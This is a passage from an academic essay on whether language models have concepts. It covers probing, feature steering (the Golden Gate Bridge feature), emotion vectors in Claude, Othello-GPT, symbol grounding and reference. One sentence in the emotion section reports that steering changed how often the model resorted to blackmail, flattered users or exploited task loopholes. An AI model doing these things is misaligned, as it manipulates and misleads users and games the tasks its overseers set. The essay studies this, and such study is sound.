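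The third condition is the hardest to explain. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies cause a certain neural state in a frog, and occasionally bees do too. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents flies-or-bees, and the frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. Fodor faced the same difficulty with foxes at dusk. The first two conditions don't help, because the bee causes the state and the state causes the snap, just as with a fly.

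The usual solution is to appeal to function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. Similarly, the frog's state helped its ancestors survive by getting them to catch flies. Its function is therefore to detect flies, and a bee that sets it off causes an error. Training might play the role of evolution in a language model. Whether training can give a state the function of tracking anything beyond text is the subject of a later section.

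Yetman rejects the third condition. He argues that a driver who reads an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a city map that gets only the highways right will serve a driver who never leaves them. So accuracy alone doesn't explain success, and inaccuracy alone doesn't explain failure. This seems right, but it doesn't show that something could be a representation without being able to be wrong. His second map is wrong about most of the city, which it could not be unless it represented the city.

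### Repairing a verb

Millière and Buckner show how to test these conditions with a small example, the hypothesis that a model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural.

The researcher first records a model's activations on many sentences whose subjects she has marked as singular or plural. She trains a probe on some of these activations and tests it on the rest. If the probe is accurate on the new sentences, the activations carry information about grammatical number.

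Next she erases that information and leaves as much else as possible intact. This makes models worse at choosing the verb. If a model still chose the right verbs, the information would be unused, like the map's information about ink.

The last step is to test whether a mistake came from misrepresenting the subject. Suppose the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". Either it represented the subject as plural, or it represented the subject correctly and went wrong later. To simplify, let one coordinate of the activation stand for grammatical number, with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. If the coordinate is +0.8, the researcher changes it to −1 and runs the rest of the model again. If the model now writes "is", this is some evidence that it had misrepresented the subject. If the coordinate was already −0.9, the mistake arose elsewhere.

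Fixing one wrong verb by moving the coordinate to −1 proves little, because that change would probably make "is" more likely no matter what caused the mistake. The evidence is much better if the coordinate usually has the wrong sign when the verb is wrong, but rarely when it is right.

Millière and Buckner add that even this pattern would not be enough without a theory of what the state is for. Without one, +0.8 is just the value that "The key to the cabinets" causes, and it is no more a mistake than the frog's snap. Such a theory is easy to supply here, because a state that matched the subject's grammatical number improved the model's predictions, so training plausibly gave the state the function of matching it. The same theory is harder to apply to a bridge, because a bridge, unlike a subject's number, is not a fact about the text itself.

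### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for interpretable directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, by training sparse autoencoders on its middle layer. The largest autoencoder learned about 34 million directions, but roughly 65 per cent were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. One of the active directions became famous as the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

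A feature is sensitive to the bridge if it is active when the bridge comes up. Anthropic reported that this feature was active on discussions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

A feature for bridges in general would also be active in all these cases, so sensitivity isn't enough. The feature must also be specific to the Golden Gate Bridge, meaning that it is active only when that bridge comes up. To measure this, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations on a scale from 0 (the text has nothing to do with the bridge) to 3 (the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the text cleanly). Essentially all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Weaker ones also occurred on references to similar bridges, other monuments and tourist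 attractions.

A LessWrong forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the feature is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. This is compatible with the ratings, because text about the bridge is rare. Suppose 100 out of a million tokens concern the bridge and activate the feature strongly, while 900 others activate it weakly. Then every strong activation is about the bridge, but 90 per cent of all activations are not. A comment on the post suggests ignoring activations below about half the maximum. The label would then fit better, but it would describe only part of what the feature does, because the model's later layers receive the weak activations too.

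The researchers also used the feature to steer the model. Claude normally replied that it had no physical form when asked about it. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and suspension cables. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version of the model.

This shows that the direction can make the model write about the bridge. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use, because the setting was far outside the normal range. A better test of use would be to remove the feature when it is active at normal strength and check whether the model can still answer questions about the bridge. The experiment also provides little evidence about misrepresentation, because the researchers put the state there themselves. A more relevant error would occur if a photograph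 of another red suspension bridge strongly activated the feature and led the model to name the wrong bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to check whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Anthropic, used more varied tests. It began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over these stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left one vector per emotion. They then removed from each vector the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

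Vectors made in this way might track only the vocabulary of emotional stories. To rule that out, the researchers wrote a message in which a user says that she feels great, has just taken some Tylenol and would like more. Two versions differed only in one digit of the dose, which was either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. The "terrified" vector showed no clear difference in early layers, but in later layers it was considerably more active for the larger dose, which is life-threatening. The user expressed no fear, so the vector seems to have tracked the danger of the situation. Negation gave a similar result. At the word for the emotion, the emotion's vector was about as active in early layers for "not feeling" as for "feeling", but by the late layers it was close to zero for the negated version.

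To test whether the model uses these representations, the researchers gave it pairs drawn from 64 activities and recorded which it chose. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. An activity's score correlated positively with how strongly it activated the "blissful" vector (0.71) and negatively with how strongly it activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

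They then added emotion vectors to the activations for half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a model that had been indifferent between two activities would choose one of them about 77 per cent of the time if "blissful" were added to it, and about 15 per cent of the time if "hostile" were added instead. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect closely followed the original correlation (0.85). The study also reports that the vectors affected how often the model resorted to blackmail, flattered users or exploited loopholes in its tasks.

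This is better evidence of use than the Golden Gate experiment, because many vectors had effects of different sizes, each in the direction expected from its label. The researchers also looked for a state that would track a character's emotion throughout a conversation, even when the character hid it. They trained a probe to distinguish 15 emotions, and it was right between 39 and 83 per cent of the time on new dialogues of the same kinds, compared with under 7 per cent for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The probe had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. So a probe can pass the standard test for information without detecting what the researcher thinks it detects.

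The vectors that did generalise mostly encoded the emotion relevant to the current or coming phrase, and the study found no lasting mood in the chatbot. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to "functional emotions", Sofroniew and colleagues' term for the effects they found, because emotions in animals reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, while the vectors only modulate the output. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the model has something like emotions. It need not affect the claim that the model has concepts of emotions, since a novelist can use the concept of terror to decide what a character does next without being terrified.

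### Othello-GPT and its heuristics

An error is easier to define in the board game Othello, because the moves so far determine the position exactly. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then become the player's.

Yetman reports that, at best, 99.99 per cent of Othello-GPT's moves were legal. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who built the model, then retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. When they tested it on games that included the missing quarter, 99.98 per cent of its moves were still legal, which a table of memorised games could not have achieved.

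Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes how Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square on an Othello board from the activations. Their more flexible, non-linear probes had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. But the activations might record only the list of moves, and the probes might have learned the rules of Othello and computed the position from those moves.

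Editing the activations helps to settle whether the model uses the board position that the probe detects. Suppose that in one row the player to move has a disc on the first square, her opponent has one on the second, and the third is empty. She may play on the third square because that traps the opponent's disc. If researchers edit the activations so that the probe reads the second square as hers, a move to the third no longer traps anything in that row. A model that uses this state should stop predicting the move, unless it traps discs in another direction. Li and colleagues made edits of this kind, and the predictions changed to match the edited board, even when no legal game could reach that board. The edits would not have had this effect if the model did not use the information the probe detects.

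Later studies gave more mixed results. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same position allow the same continuations, so a system with a coherent model of the board should treat them alike. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues developed tests based on this idea and found that systems that did well on the usual tests varied in how coherent their internal models were. Other researchers found the "bag of heuristics" mentioned earlier instead of one coherent rule.

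The network may still represent the squares even though it uses heuristics to work out who owns each disc, because a state that results from a patchwork of rules can carry information, affect the output and be wrong. The finding does count against the stronger claim that the network understands what makes a disc change sides, since a person who understands that applies one rule to every line on the board.

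Goldstein and Levinstein also caution that a network that tracks the Othello board may be tracking the structure of its training sequences without representing physical objects. The rules of Othello resemble a grammar that permits some sequences of moves and forbids others.

### From features to conceptual understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge amount to conceptual understanding. They regard this as the most basic of three kinds of understanding, below understanding facts and understanding general principles.

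1. To understand something is to grasp how its various aspects hang together.
2. A concept achieves this for one thing or property by bringing its different appearances under a single representation.
3. Next-token prediction rewards models for forming such representations. "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and "the orange bridge in SF" call for similar continuations, which differ from those for the Brooklyn Bridge.
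4. Models do form them. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is both sensitive and specific.
5. These representations affect what the model does, as steering shows.
6. The model can apply them correctly or incorrectly, either because training selected them for a function or because people assess the model's outputs.
7. So models have a functional analogue of conceptual understanding.

They add that later steps in each layer can link a feature to others, such as "cat" to "mammal" and "furriness". This matters to anyone who thinks a concept depends on its role in inference. The second premise is close to Millikan's view that having a concept means being able to identify the same thing again. A follower of Brandom would say the premise requires too little.

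Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that any efficient predictor has to form internal variables that correlate with whatever produced its data. Suppose that each of 100 descriptions of the bridge makes the same 100 continuations more likely. Storing every link separately takes 10,000 numbers. Routing them all through one intermediate variable takes 200 (100 for the links in and 100 for the links out). Training that favours compact solutions will tend to find this variable, and it will correlate with the bridge. According to the objection, finding such a variable is evidence that the model compresses its data well, but not that it has a concept of the bridge.

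Experimental evidence supports the idea that prediction alone produces such variables. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of symbols generated by processes with hidden states. The activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, sometimes in a fractal pattern. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence that transformers represent hidden structure in their environment. A sceptic can instead conclude that such variables appear wherever prediction requires them.

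Beckmann and Queloz agree that correlation isn't enough, so their fifth and sixth premises add that the feature plays a causal role and that the model can misapply it. These premises rule out variables that have no effect on the output. But the descriptions in the example affect the continuations only through the intermediate variable, and training kept that variable because it improved the predictions. It therefore passes the tests of use and function as easily as the test of information. A variable for cold weather in a program that learned to forecast electricity demand would too.

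It is probably best to accept this. It isn't absurd to say that the forecasting program represents cold weather, though few people would say that it has the concept of cold. The three conditions are then conditions on representation, and having a concept takes more. Beckmann and Queloz claim only a functional analogue of conceptual understanding, and say that the comparison with human concepts holds on some theories of concepts. Sensitivity and specificity are good evidence that a model can recognise the bridge under different descriptions, and steering shows that the feature affects the output. None of this shows that the model can combine the feature freely with others, as the generality constraint requires.

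### The sceptical reading

Besides Othello-GPT, Yetman cites an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick against the sceptical view that a language model is a look-up table, much like Blockhead. They gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time, against about 13 per cent by chance. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that the codes went with different names but the relations between the colours stayed the same. Memorised pairs could no longer help, but the model still scored 36 per cent.

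A defender of the view might propose a table that accepts approximate matches to its entries. A translation program using such a table could translate "kitty" as *chaton* because the word shares pairs of letters with the entry "kitten". Yetman replies that such a program already represents features of its input. That is fair, but representing that a word contains "ki" is very different from representing cats.

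The philosopher Lisa Titus's view doesn't depend on tables, though Yetman lists her among their defenders. In Millière and Buckner's summary, she argued in 2024 that sensitivity to statistical properties explains the behaviour of language models better than sensitivity to meaning does. Someone could hold this and accept every experimental result above. On this reading, the Golden Gate Bridge feature corresponds to a kind of text that is likely to continue with words such as "fog", "cables" and "San Francisco". Texts in Greek and Japanese can belong to that kind, and steering makes the model write as if it were continuing a text of that kind. The "terrified" vector likewise corresponds to passages that people tend to follow with expressions of alarm, so someone who holds this view can explain both states without referring to a bridge or to fear.

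This reading is simpler, since everyone agrees that the models learned from the statistics of text. But a statistical explanation doesn't exclude one in terms of meaning. One could explain a taxi driver's route by the activity of his neurons without denying that he knows the city. The statistics also depend on what the words are about. A Greek description of the Golden Gate Bridge and "the orange bridge in SF" share no words, and the obvious thing they have in common is the bridge. The sceptic can answer that they also have similar continuations, and that pretraining rewards only the prediction of continuations. Yetman, who argues that models have representations, takes no position on whether they represent anything beyond text.

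The two readings differ on what counts as a mistake. Suppose a travel blog keeps placing the Golden Gate Bridge in Los Angeles, and an internal state leads the model to continue the blog with "Los Angeles". The state has worked correctly if its function is to predict text, but if its function is to keep track of the bridge, it has misrepresented where the bridge is.

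## What a model's concepts refer to, if it has any

An internal state that places the Golden Gate Bridge in Los Angeles misrepresents the bridge only if the state is about the bridge in the first place. Some critics argue that nothing inside a model trained on text could be about a bridge, because the model has had contact only with words. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A concept must be connected to what it is about, and the connection must not depend on someone else's interpretation.
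2. Training on text supplies no such connection.
3. So a model trained only on text has no concepts.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols a program manipulates could have meanings of their own, a question that became known as the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his example of a learner who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters she looks up leads only to more characters, never to a horse or a river. Someone who could already read Chinese would find the dictionary useful because she would know what the words in the definitions meant.

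Language models use vectors in place of symbols. Words with similar uses have similar vectors, so the vectors' positions are less arbitrary than the shapes of Chinese characters. But a position is still only a relation to other vectors, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think models face a version of Harnad's problem, which they call the vector grounding problem.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument of this kind in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers each person in the other's place. The octopus has never come across the things the messages describe, and its own messages seem to have no meaning except what the islanders read into them.

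Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would be found out, for instance when asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop this prediction because language models often answer such questions plausibly. The octopus presumably still couldn't pick out a coconut it was shown, but Putnam couldn't pick out an elm either, and his word "elm" still referred to elms. The remaining claim is that the octopus's messages would have no meaning of their own even if nobody ever noticed the switch, and reading more of them could not settle that.

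"Grounding" can also mean linking a word to sensory images, other words or database entries. Coelho Mollo and Millière set these senses aside because each links one representation to another. For them, the relevant kind is referential grounding, which links a representation to the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that this is the relevant kind but argues that their solution fails.

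### Content as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. They point out that people understand "perpetual motion machine" although nothing could be one. Even "postage stamp", which does have referents, doesn't seem to get its meaning from them. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass or sell them entirely online, and we would still recognise them as stamps, because people would pay for them to have letters delivered. Piantadosi and Hill think the concept's role in relation to payment, letters and delivery largely determines what it is.

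If they are right, a learner might be able to work out the roles of concepts from text alone, because people used those concepts to produce the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Although its training data included no zinc ions, it often correctly arranged the parts of a protein that surround one.

To explain how a network of numbers could contain such roles, they use Church encoding, a technique from mathematical logic. It makes the items in one system behave like the items in another. Fractions are a simple example. A computer that can store only whole numbers can store a half as the pair (1, 2) and a third as (1, 3), provided that it follows these rules:

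- (*a*, *b*) + (*c*, *d*) = (*ad* + *bc*, *bd*)
- (*a*, *b*) × (*c*, *d*) = (*ac*, *bd*)
- (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) are the same fraction if *ad* = *bc*

Adding (1, 2) and (1, 3) gives (5, 6), or five sixths. The pair (1, 2) is the same fraction as (2, 4) because 1 × 4 = 2 × 2.

The pair (1, 2) can represent a half or a chess club's record of one win in two games, depending on the rules for combining pairs. If the pairs are records, (1, 2) and (1, 3) add up to (2, 5), two wins in five games, and (1, 2) is different from (2, 4). Similarly, Piantadosi and Hill argue that to tell what a model's states mean, one has to examine how the states interact, not just the model's architecture, training data or training objective.

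### One structure, many referents

The trouble with this reply is that the same structure can fit different things equally well. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, illustrate this with "and", the word that suits conceptual role theories best. An electronic gate that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high has the same structure as "and", but its voltages need not stand for truth and falsehood. Even if they do, the structure doesn't determine which voltage stands for which. The gate computes "and" if a high voltage means true, but it computes "or" if a low voltage means true, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

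Putnam showed that the problem is general. Suppose we swap Paris with a particular elm, so that the word "Paris" refers to the elm, and "is a city" applies to the elm and to every city except Paris. The sentence "Paris is a city" is still true. If we reinterpret every other word by the same swap, every sentence keeps its truth value and every valid inference remains valid. So the relations among sentences can't determine whether "Paris" refers to a city or a tree.

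Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, applies a similar idea to next-word prediction and calls the result an "ambiguity barrier". The argument concerns two communities whose worlds are so different that they share no concepts. By coincidence, they have the same number of concepts, use the same words for them, and are equally likely to use any given word in any given context. If each language had only two words, "mip" and "dax" might mean day and night in one and high and low tide in the other, and the words would alternate in both. A model trained on text from either community would learn the same probabilities, so those probabilities wouldn't show which concepts the words express.

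This is easy to imagine with two words but much harder with a whole vocabulary, since days also go with sunlight, breakfast and office hours, and each further association rules out some alternatives. Nissani assumes that a matching world is possible without constructing one, and leaves out synonyms and words with several meanings. The experiment described earlier, in which researchers matched pictures to words using geometry alone, suggests that real structures are often distinctive. Putnam's argument is harder to avoid because it gives a rule for reinterpreting any language, however rich. One could reply that it is too contrived for "is a city" to apply to the elm and every city but one, but that reply requires something besides conceptual role to help fix what words refer to.

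Both arguments show that relations among words don't determine reference. They would show that a model's words lack reference only if a speaker must be able to tell from what is in her head what her words refer to. Putnam's two look-alikes, one surrounded by H2O and the other by XYZ, can't do that either, yet their words refer. Nissani thinks people avoid the ambiguity because they also learn concepts and how words map onto them, and counts relations to the physical world as part of what they learn. On this account, a connection to the world resolves the ambiguity. But the model's training text is also connected to the world, since only one of the two communities wrote it.

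Piantadosi and Hill can accept some of this, since they regard reference as part of the role of some concepts but not others. But for concepts such as elm, they still need to explain how a model's states could be connected to the trees.

### Inheriting reference from other speakers

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) offers such an account by rejecting the second premise. Suppose Luke first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a single sentence, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel did. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though his one substantial belief about Peano is true only of Gödel. If ants happened to leave tracks in the sand that looked like the same sentence, the tracks would not refer to anyone.

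Luke has no more experience of Peano than the ants have, but he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. In the picture that Saul Kripke made famous, someone first gives a thing a name, others pick up the name from that person, and later uses refer to the thing through this chain. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the inputs to a language model are words with histories, not just shapes. A word's history can fix what it refers to even if its user knows nothing about that thing.

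The theory that words inherit their reference deals neatly with the ambiguity barrier. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings, and point out that a model trained on it would plausibly end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English. On the inheritance theory, the two models' words would still refer to different things, because the words have different histories.

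Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models belong to a linguistic community. Their last example is Izzy, whose only contact with the world since birth has been through a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would say he can refer to Peano. The example is good evidence that a speaker can refer to things without seeing or touching them. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out, so his case doesn't show that a system without wants could do the same.

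They also address only whether a model's words refer, which is a different question from whether the model has concepts. The word "Peano" in a printed book refers to Peano, but the book has no concept of him. For a model to gain a concept of Peano from the word, some internal state would have to inherit the word's reference and function as a concept.

### Do inherited words need intentions?

Kripke required more than a causal chain: someone who picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. If he hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some such intention may be necessary, but they think it could be very slight, since small children use names successfully without thinking about linguistic communities. They leave open whether a model could have such an intention.

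Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that it couldn't. They first try to show that intentions matter even for ordinary nouns. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would say Sita's statement was false, although her listeners took her to mean the baseball bat. What she meant by "bat" therefore seems to depend on her intention rather than on the most natural interpretation.

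According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita has the required intention if her thought about a flying mammal leads her to say the words, even if she doesn't consciously think about language. They argue that models lack even this kind of intention. Splitting text into tokens discards information about which strings are meaningful, the vector for "bat" is the same for the animal and the piece of sports equipment, and training rewards a model only for predicting tokens. In their view, readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced the output. This would explain how people learn things from chatbots whose sentences mean nothing.

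The claim about vectors is true of a token's embedding but not of its activations, which vary with context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that vectors can be interpreted in many ways, so a difference between two activations for "bat" doesn't make either one about an animal. But this is the permutation problem again, which the word's causal history is meant to solve.

The appeal to intentions also adds less to the case against concepts than it seems to. If having an implicit intention just means that a concept leads someone to produce the words that express it, then a model would have such an intention if its concept of flying mammals led it to write "bat". To show that models lack these intentions, one would first have to show that they lack the concepts.

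However, Hattiangadi and Schoubye show that causal history alone can't explain what a name refers to. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 that a system's name refers to the main source of the information the system associates with it, whether or not the system has intentions. But millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of what a model has learned under that name comes from a famous boxer, a chatbot that told a customer called Muhammad his credit score would, on this proposal, be talking about the boxer. Something about the present use has to select one history from many. Intentions do this in people, and the activations that carry information from the customer's record might do it in a model, but that would need testing.

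### What training selects for

According to the third reply, training itself can give a model states that are about the world. On this view, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of carrying it, as the frog's fly-detecting state does. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that models easily meet the first condition, because the people who wrote the training text had interacted with the world. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on similar chains of testimony.

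The condition about function is more difficult. In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that what a system's parts represent depends on what the whole system is for. The function of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model trained only to predict text, was to produce likely continuations. To do that, it needed information about words, and it could represent the words "skin" and "rash" without representing skin or rashes. A chatbot that diagnoses illnesses needs states that track a patient's condition, even if it too handles only text, because it fails if it says she has shingles and she doesn't.

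Butlin thought that common sentences explained GPT-3's score of 64 per cent on one trivia test better than representations of facts about the world did. The model could name the English king before John because sentences that put Richard I before John are common, and one would expect it to repeat popular mistakes for the same reason. People could use GPT-3 to answer questions, but in Butlin's view this use can't determine what the model's states represent, because it had not shaped the model, just as using a book as a doorstop doesn't shape the book.

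Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the immediate function of a language model is to predict tokens, but they think it can have further functions that involve the world. Their main argument appeals to preference training, in which people compare a model's answers. Suppose a model was trained on many texts claiming that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and it gives that answer with a probability of 0.6 and the opposite answer with a probability of 0.4. People who care only about accuracy prefer the second answer, and training changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9. Training also gives more influence to any state that led the model towards the right answer by carrying information about the wall, and it does so because the answer was true. They conclude that such a state has acquired the function of tracking a fact about the world.

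This contradicts Butlin less than it might seem to, since he was writing about a model without such training, and his theory allows later modification to give a system new functions. The argument's weakest point is its assumption that people reward truth. They reward what they believe to be true, and sometimes what merely sounds good. If they shared the mistake about the Great Wall, the same training would strengthen it. One could therefore say that the selected states have the function of tracking people's opinions. Where those opinions are mostly accurate, selection doesn't clearly favour saying that the states track opinions over saying that they track the truth, just as it is unclear whether the frog's state is for detecting flies or small dark moving things.

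Training on problems with checkable answers avoids this difficulty, because whether a program passes its test doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. But this training mainly selects for states that track facts about numbers and programs. Preference training has limited coverage too. If nobody compared two answers about elms, it is unclear how the training could have given any state the function of tracking elms.

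Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough by itself to give a model states that are about the world. Their best example is a model trained on board-game moves, such as Othello-GPT, which tracks the board because this helps it predict legal moves. Every game in its training data obeyed the rules, so tracking the board never made its predictions worse. Ordinary text contains many mistakes, and a model that always tracked the truth would predict the mistaken passages badly. The example therefore gives only limited support for the claim that prediction selects for states about bridges or trees.

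In a comment on their article, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune the controllers that keep machines running steadily, and asks what the difference is. One could reply that a thermostat's controller represents temperature minimally but has no concept of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that grounded states amount to understanding, and they allow that a model's states may have contents that match no human concept. A state that looks like the concept of an elm might track a mixture of facts about elms and about what readers find convincing.

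### Pictures and bodies

Many current models accept pictures as well as text, and some control robots. Harnad would regard this as progress, since his own solution was to connect symbols with sensory representations. Anders Søgaard made the related proposal of grounding a language model's word vectors by mapping them onto a vision model's vectors for the corresponding objects. But this mapping connects one set of vectors with another, and doesn't explain what makes the second set about objects. Eichholtz (2023) criticises the proposal in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*.

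Piantadosi and Hill think pictures would enrich a model's concepts but wouldn't give it its first ones. They compare this with the discovery that water is H2O, which enriched a concept people already had. Pictures would not solve the permutation problem if they only added more relations among internal states, because Putnam's swap could cover those states too. But the fact that a camera and an actual tree produced the picture could help.

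If words can inherit their reference from other speakers, a system needs neither pictures nor a body to refer with words that people already use, as Izzy's case suggests. Pictures and bodies might matter for new names, since a system with a camera could name something that nobody had described to it. They would not be enough to satisfy Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who object that a transformer performs the same operations on vectors whether these encode sentences, images or brain scans, and cannot distinguish between them.

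Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither pictures nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model's states to refer to things in the world. A model that receives pixels may have learned only patterns of pixels, and attaching a language model to a robot doesn't change what training selected its states for. But they attach more importance to recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of movement. Some of these systems' states persist through training because they help the robot act successfully. If training kept a state because it makes a robot's hand close on a cup, people's opinions about cups do much less to explain why the state is there.

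### An elm, justice and a new name

Putnam could refer to elms while knowing almost nothing about them. A language model can list many differences between elms and beeches, so on a conceptual role theory it has a richer concept of elms than he had. But the same role would fit a similar tree on another planet. If reference is inherited, the model's word "elm" refers to the elms on Earth, as long as the model belongs to the community of speakers or defers to it in some other way. On the selection theory, the word also refers to those elms if training rewarded accurate answers about them. If it didn't, the result is much less clear.

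"Justice" suits conceptual role theories better. Piantadosi and Hill use it as an example of a meaningful word with no obvious referent. A model could have much of the concept if its states connected justice with fairness, punishment and desert in the right ways. A causal chain is harder to trace because nobody ever pointed at justice and named it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that people acquire concepts such as democracy through social practices and conventions, and models might join the end of that chain. Preference training can reward answers that people consider just, but people disagree about justice, and no independent measurement can show who is right. A model's state could therefore track what its raters call just, and it is hard to say what other fact it should have tracked.

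A name that the model has just coined is the hardest case. Suppose a gardener describes the lopsided elm by her gate and asks a chatbot for a name, and it writes "Old Corrick". The name immediately has a small conceptual role, since Old Corrick is a lopsided elm near a gate, but other trees fit that description. No chain in the training data leads from the name to the tree, because nobody has used the name before. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They have compared language models to copying devices, and a copy can preserve what a name referred to in the original, but a new name has no original from which to get its reference.

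The gardener's words can link the chatbot's reply to the tree. Her phrase "the elm by my gate" refers to the tree, and the reply gives a name to whatever she was talking about. If she adopts the name, her later uses of it refer to the tree in the ordinary way. Whether the chatbot's first use of the name also refers to the tree depends on whether naming something requires an intention to name it.

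Training can't have selected a state for tracking Old Corrick in particular, but it may have selected a general mechanism for attaching new names to things described in a conversation. Ruth Millikan's theory of functions allows for this. If a chameleon turns a shade that no chameleon has turned before, the new shade still has the function of matching what the animal is sitting on, because the mechanism that produced it evolved to do that. If a model has a mechanism of this kind, "Old Corrick" could refer to the tree from its first use. If the chatbot instead invents a botanist called Corrick and cites her as an authority on elms, the name has a conceptual role, and training may have selected the mechanism that produced it, but there is nobody for it to refer to.

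## Whether models can combine concepts freely

A language model might have states that refer to Jerry, to Paul and to loving, and still lack these concepts because it can't combine them. Under Evans's generality constraint, anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry.

Chatbots handle both sentences easily, but this is weak evidence that they combine concepts freely, because their training text contains a vast number of sentences about who loves whom. Better evidence comes from how their vectors combine and from how well networks handle combinations that researchers kept out of their training data.

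### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The classic argument that neural networks cannot combine concepts properly comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). It starts from what they called systematicity, which means that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Someone who learned English from a phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that, and thought seems to be systematic too. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that this is true even of most animals. It would be very odd if an animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

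They explained systematicity by saying that the two thoughts have the same parts. If "Jerry", "loves" and "Paul" each contribute the same thing to both, whoever can build one thought can build the other. Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. Idioms are an exception, since someone can know what "kicked" and "bucket" mean without knowing that "kicked the bucket" means "died".

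A conventional computer program can store symbols for the parts of an expression and apply rules to their arrangement. The networks of the 1980s instead learned the strength of the connections between their units, based on how often things occurred together. Such a network could learn to go from "A and B" to "A", but only because its training had linked those particular units.

If neural networks can't explain systematicity, they are the wrong theory of the mind, and if they explain it by building a symbol system out of network parts, they describe only how the brain implements that system. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that an ordinary computer is also a network of simple units that switch one another on and off, but nobody explains its symbol processing in those terms.

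Only the first half of the dilemma threatens the claim that language models have concepts. A model that implemented a symbol system would not rival Fodor's theory of the mind, but it could satisfy the generality constraint, which does not require any particular mechanism. Fodor and Pylyshyn also treated systematicity as a fact about minds that a theory must explain, whereas Evans made free combination a condition of having concepts.

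### Why adding vectors is not enough

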